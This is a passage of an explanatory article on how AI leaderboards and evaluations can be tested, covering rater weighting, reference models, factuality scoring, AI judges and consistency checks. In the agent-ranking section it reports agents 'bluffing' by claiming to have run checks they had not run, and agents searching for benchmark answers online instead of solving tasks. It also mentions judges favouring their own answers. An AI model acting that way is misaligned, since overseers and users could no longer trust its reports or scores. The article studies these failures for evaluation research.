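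Direct comparisons between systems with very different ratings can test a ranking without an answer key. Because rating gaps add up, the gaps between neighbors predict how a strong system will do against a much weaker one. In the earlier example where three quarters of votes were guesses, the predicted lead was 141 points and the actual lead was 86. A shortfall like this suggests that some votes are guesses. But a ranking can pass this test perfectly even if it is based entirely on style or if perceived quality has leveled off.

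Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, have the same limitation, because they help to identify erratic judges but not judges that consistently apply the wrong standard. If a judge flips a coin for every pair, a quarter of all groups of three systems will form a cycle on average, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A judge that always chooses the longer answer produces none. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated the reliability of several AI judges from their comparisons alone, and found that the estimates closely matched how rarely each judge produced cycles.

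If a platform publishes its votes, outsiders can test how well the ranking model fits them, but only the operator can plant errors or repeat comparisons on the live site. The operator may have a commercial interest in the result. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue has reached $100 million, from evaluations it sells to AI laboratories and other companies. If platforms released saved answers, independent researchers could run most of these tests with their own raters.

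### Harder requests and expert raters

If raters cannot see the differences between strong systems, a platform can use harder requests to make the differences larger, or find raters who see more, but each remedy works only temporarily. In the earlier series of six systems, each perceived gap was half the one before, and the public saw only 12.5 points between systems 5 and 6. Experts with four times the public's discrimination would see 50 points there, but their gap would also shrink to 12.5 points two systems later, between systems 7 and 8. If each system is a new generation, the experts keep the ranking informative for two more generations.

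Expert time is also scarce. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. If comparing two solutions took a full day, the 384 decisive votes needed to confirm a 50-point gap would take one expert more than a year and a half of working days. The model gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, so even these would give experts little basis for telling it apart from a slightly better model.

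### Weighting raters by reliability

Statistical models can get more out of the existing votes by giving more weight to reliable raters. In the judge-aware framework that Xu and colleagues proposed in January 2026, each judge k has their own discrimination γₖ, and each system i has a score sᵢ:

P(judge k prefers system i to system j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

When a judge's γ is near zero, that judge's votes barely affect the scores. Only relative values matter, so the fit sets the scale by making the scores average zero and the γ values multiply to one.

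This can improve a ranking when some judges are much noisier than others. Xu and colleagues had ten AI judges compare answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena. A standard fit ranked GPT-4 third, but the weighted fit ranked it first, as people did. The rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.970 to 0.996. In another test, the two judges with the highest estimated γ were the two the researchers had chosen beforehand as high-quality.

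*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses the mixture of informed votes and guesses described earlier, but estimates the informed share separately for each rater. It can then correct for guesses that would distort ordinary ratings. Aczel and Theis did the research while working for Mabyduck, which sells rankings of this kind.

Neither method can correct a shared bias. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent given the systems' scores and each judge's γ, and they leave shared biases to future work. When judges share a bias, weighting can make the ranking worse. Suppose style and capability are unrelated, and three judges respond only to style while a fourth responds only to capability, with equal strength. Treating the judges equally puts about 60% of pairs in the right order of capability, because the fourth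 judge still has a quarter of the influence. A weighted fit favors the three judges who agree and gives the fourth a γ near zero, so it ranks the systems by style and puts only 50% of pairs in the right order.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotator's ability by how well their votes agree with the overall ranking, and explicitly assumes that most annotators vote responsibly. Ability can be negative, and Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding annotators who score too low. This would catch people who vote maliciously or at random, but it could also exclude the experts on questions that only a few experts understand.

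Questions with known answers are a better basis for the weights. If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one vote from the first counts as much as about five from the second. A platform could estimate these accuracies from planted errors or verified tasks. The weights would then reflect correctness instead of agreement, but only for the kinds of errors that the test questions cover.

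### Fixed reference models

Arena voters became harsher over time, even towards unchanged models. A platform can measure this drift by keeping some unchanged models in its comparisons. If voters reject both answers from a fixed set of older models in 15% of comparisons one month and 21% six months later, the platform can subtract the six-point rise from other models' later rejection rates.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the researchers tried this on 18 frequently judged models whose versions had not changed. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from votes on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. This reduced the average increase in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

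The correction works because nearly all the models drifted together. It does not remove a constant bias, such as a preference for long answers, and it does not help raters see differences between new models.

Reference models also become less useful as the field advances. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models as the fixed opponent for all the others. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, was the worst choice. On about 500 of 750 requests it beat every other model, so those requests gave almost no information about how the others compared. Very weak models were also poor references, and mid-ranked models worked best.

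A mid-ranked model today will be a weak one in a year, so a platform has to keep adding new reference models and comparing them with the old ones. Each step from old references to new ones adds some error. If one step has a margin of error of 5 points, nine steps have a combined margin of about 15, more than half the 26-point range of Arena's top ten in November 2026.

### Scoring facts and outcomes

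Another remedy is to rely less on opinion. In July 2026, Arena launched a version of its ranking that combines votes with fact checks. It had labeled over two million claims that models made in real conversations, drawn from about 130,000 comparisons on its text arena and 40,000 on its search arena. By default, the combined Bradley–Terry fit gives factuality a weight of 25% and preference 75%. If this works roughly like a weighted average, a model that trails by 60 points on factuality needs a preference lead of more than 20 points to stay ahead. Preference leads that large are rare at the top of the text ranking.

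Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that the platform extracts claims it can check on the web and has several verifiers examine each one. It warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. A web check also can't show whether a new proof is valid or a business plan is sound, and a model may draw the wrong conclusion from true facts.

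Arena's agent ranking, also new in 2026, dispenses with pairwise votes. People give an agent (a model that can use tools) a real job, such as writing software or analyzing data, and Arena scores what happens. The platform picks the model at random for each session. This matters because if users chose for themselves, they might give the hardest jobs to the strongest models and make those models look worse. The first version of the ranking averaged five signals:

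| Signal | What decides it |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed success | Whether the user presses the approve or disapprove button |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise or more complaints |
| Response to corrections | Whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake |
| Recovery from errors | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist |

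The first three signals depend on users' verdicts, so an agent can still score well by convincing users that flawed work is sound. The last two don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they measure how smoothly an agent works rather than whether its final result is correct. Arena updated the signals on 18 November 2026.

People who use an agent for real work have an advantage over visitors to a chat arena because they may find out whether the program runs or the numbers add up, though perhaps not before they give their rating. Arena uses the term "bluffing" for an agent presenting incomplete work as complete. When Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions in October 2026, it reported that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they had not run. Asking users later, for example whether the program still works after a week, would test success better than immediate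 approval.

Automatic tests don't rely on the user's judgment, but agents can pass some of them without doing the task. Kapoor et al. (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, inspected records of agent runs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the problem. A scorer that checks only the final answer would count this as a success.

Answer keys can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* reports that several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. If three of 50 reference answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 94%, and a weaker model that makes the same mistakes as the key could beat it. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors will be errors in the key. Experts then have to recheck every answer that differs from the key, which takes much less time than checking all the answers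 but again depends on human judgment. Running a program, or having a computer check every step of a proof, avoids this problem as long as the task is stated correctly.

### AI judges in place of voters

AI judges are cheap and fast, and many platforms use them to supplement or replace human votes. Several studies compare AI judges' rankings with those from human voters. The studies measure agreement differently, so the last column converts their results into the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. The conversions for LMSYS and Arena assume that scores follow a bell curve.

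| Source | Models | Reported agreement | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, one AI judge | 20 | Rank correlation 0.94 | About 89% |
| Xu and colleagues, ten weighted judges | 20 | Rank correlation 0.996 | 98–99% |
| *DR-Arena*, automated research tasks | 6 | Rank correlation 0.94 | 93% |
| Arena, model trained on votes | Over 40 | Rank correlation above 0.98 | About 94% or more |
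| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, one judge and fixed opponents | 22 | Kendall's tau 0.48 on average | 74% |

The high correlations partly reflect how different the models were. LMSYS (2024) introduced its test, Arena-Hard, because the older MT-Bench had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena but could separate only 22.6% of model pairs with 95% confidence. Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. *DR-Arena* compares only six AI systems that research questions on the web, so its rank correlation of 0.94 means that the automated and human rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent systems. The lowest figure in the table comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who used more recent models than LMSYS did. Their human ranking also covered a broader range of requests than the AI judge evaluated, so the two rankings may differ partly because they measured different things.

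Arena's *AutoEval*, launched in July 2026, uses a model trained on millions of human votes to predict which answer people would prefer. It predicted the ratings of models released after April 2026 using only data up to the end of that month. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the one with the higher human rating over 90% of the time. It also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models.

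Using a model to predict votes can produce a provisional rating within an hour, but it cannot restore the link to capability, because even a perfect predictor will repeat the voters' mistakes. A better judge of capability would have to disagree with the voters whenever they were wrong, which would lower its measured agreement with them.

AI judges also have biases. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that this preference may be justified, since stronger models may write better answers. Human votes cannot settle this when the models are more capable than the voters, but questions with verified answers can, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one is biased.

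Researchers can in principle correct for an AI judge's errors by letting it mark thousands of answers, verifying a few hundred, and adjusting the judge's average by the error they find. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no such correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half.

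For example, suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and the judge marks 95% of answers correctly, with independent errors. Half of the answers the judge marks as wrong are right. Even unlimited marking by the judge would reduce the number of verified answers researchers need by only about 45%. If both accuracies were 80%, the reduction would be 26%. This limit applies to measuring how often a model is right. A weaker judge can still rank two stronger models correctly, as some did with coding models, if its errors affect both models equally.

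Open-ended research is harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The labels are also opinions, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

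### Contradictions as evidence of error

Testers can sometimes prove a system wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that break simple logical rules. They found a strong chess engine giving opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, though a record can only improve. An AI system for bail decisions denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

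Contradictions set a minimum for a system's error rate. If a system gives incompatible answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one must be wrong. A system that does this on 10% of questions therefore has an error rate of at least 5% across both wordings. The test works no matter how capable the system is, and the person running it only has to understand the rule that the two answers must be compatible.

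In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much money someone could make by betting against a system's inconsistent forecasts. If a system gives two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning each, a trader can sell it a bet on each candidate that pays $1 for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate once the outcomes were known, so in forecasting, consistency is some evidence of capability.

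Consistency alone is not enough to rank systems, because a system can be consistently wrong. A system that gives every event a 50% chance passes the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but it is useless as a forecaster. Developers could also train a system to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate, just as they can train it to write in a style that voters like. Checks are harder to exploit when the tester keeps the rules secret and changes them often, and when a system has to give final answers before it sees the related questions.
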